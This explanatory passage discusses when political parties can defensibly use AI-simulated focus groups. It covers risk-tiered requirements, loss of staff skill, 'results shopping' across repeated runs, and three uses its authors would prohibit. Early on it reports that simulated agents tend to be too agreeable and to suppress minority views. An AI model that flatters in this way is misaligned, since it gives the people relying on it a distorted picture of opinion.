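Novelli and colleagues set out when a party can defensibly use a simulated focus group. Their main question is what the group is for. If a party wants to see how people form political views and identities by talking to one another, it needs a human group, even for internal learning. This is the use closest to deliberation. Novelli and colleagues rule out simulation here because agents tend to be too agreeable, drift from their personas and suppress minority views. If the party wants to compare a fixed set of messages or test how one holds up under attack, a simulation can help, with requirements that rise with the risk:

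| Use of the result | Minimum requirement |
|---|---|
| Internal learning, such as a rough shortlist of slogans | Personas created by a prompt alone may be enough |
| Limited and reversible decisions, such as scheduling | Personas based on real data, with human feedback to correct them |
| High-stakes decisions, such as paid advertising or targeting | Human feedback before the simulation guides what to test, and live groups or experiments before the party acts |

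Novelli, interviewed in *Here Come the Synthetic Voters* (Karpas, 2026), says some decisions are too risky to base on a simulation, such as whether to join a political alliance.

Much of this guidance depends on the faults of current models, so better models could weaken the case for it. But another of Novelli and colleagues' arguments would apply even to an accurate simulation. They argue that staff who can get results within hours will stop organising human groups that take weeks, and over several campaigns will lose the skill of interpreting them, such as telling polite agreement from real enthusiasm. Calculators may have weakened mental arithmetic in the same way, but Novelli and colleagues reply that a party can't rebuild this kind of judgement in the middle of an electoral crisis, when it needs it most. They concede that parties with no tradition of such research have less to lose and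 may gain. A council that replaced its minipublics with simulations could lose experienced facilitators and recruiters in the same way.

Jennifer Stromer-Galley, who studies campaigns at Syracuse University, told Karpas that she worries about the effect on public opinion. Politicians influence which issues people think about. If they learn what the public thinks from AI and then reflect it back to voters, the result has something artificial at its core. Human focus groups have never captured public opinion perfectly either, but their members can tell a strategist that she is asking about the wrong thing.

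Cheap simulations also make it easy to keep going until the desired answer appears, which Novelli and colleagues call "results shopping". If each run has an independent 20% chance of favouring a faction's preferred policy, the chance that at least one of ten runs does so is

$$1 - 0.8^{10} \approx 89\%.$$

Disclosing the number of runs, as Rountree and Gastil ask, would expose this. Novelli and colleagues also want one team to commission a simulation and another to interpret it, with an external audit when the stakes are high.

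Novelli and colleagues would prohibit three uses however well the method works: simulating another party's voters to design attacks, tuning messages to keep targeted groups from voting, and refining disinformation on simulated audiences. The first prohibition is the hardest to apply because parties legitimately try to win over their opponents' supporters, and the same simulated voters could help them write a persuasive leaflet or a vicious one. Novelli and colleagues admit that someone would have to enforce the prohibitions. Breaches would also be hard to discover, because a simulated focus group may leave only files on the campaign's own computers, whereas a live one involves recruiters and participants who can talk to a journalist.
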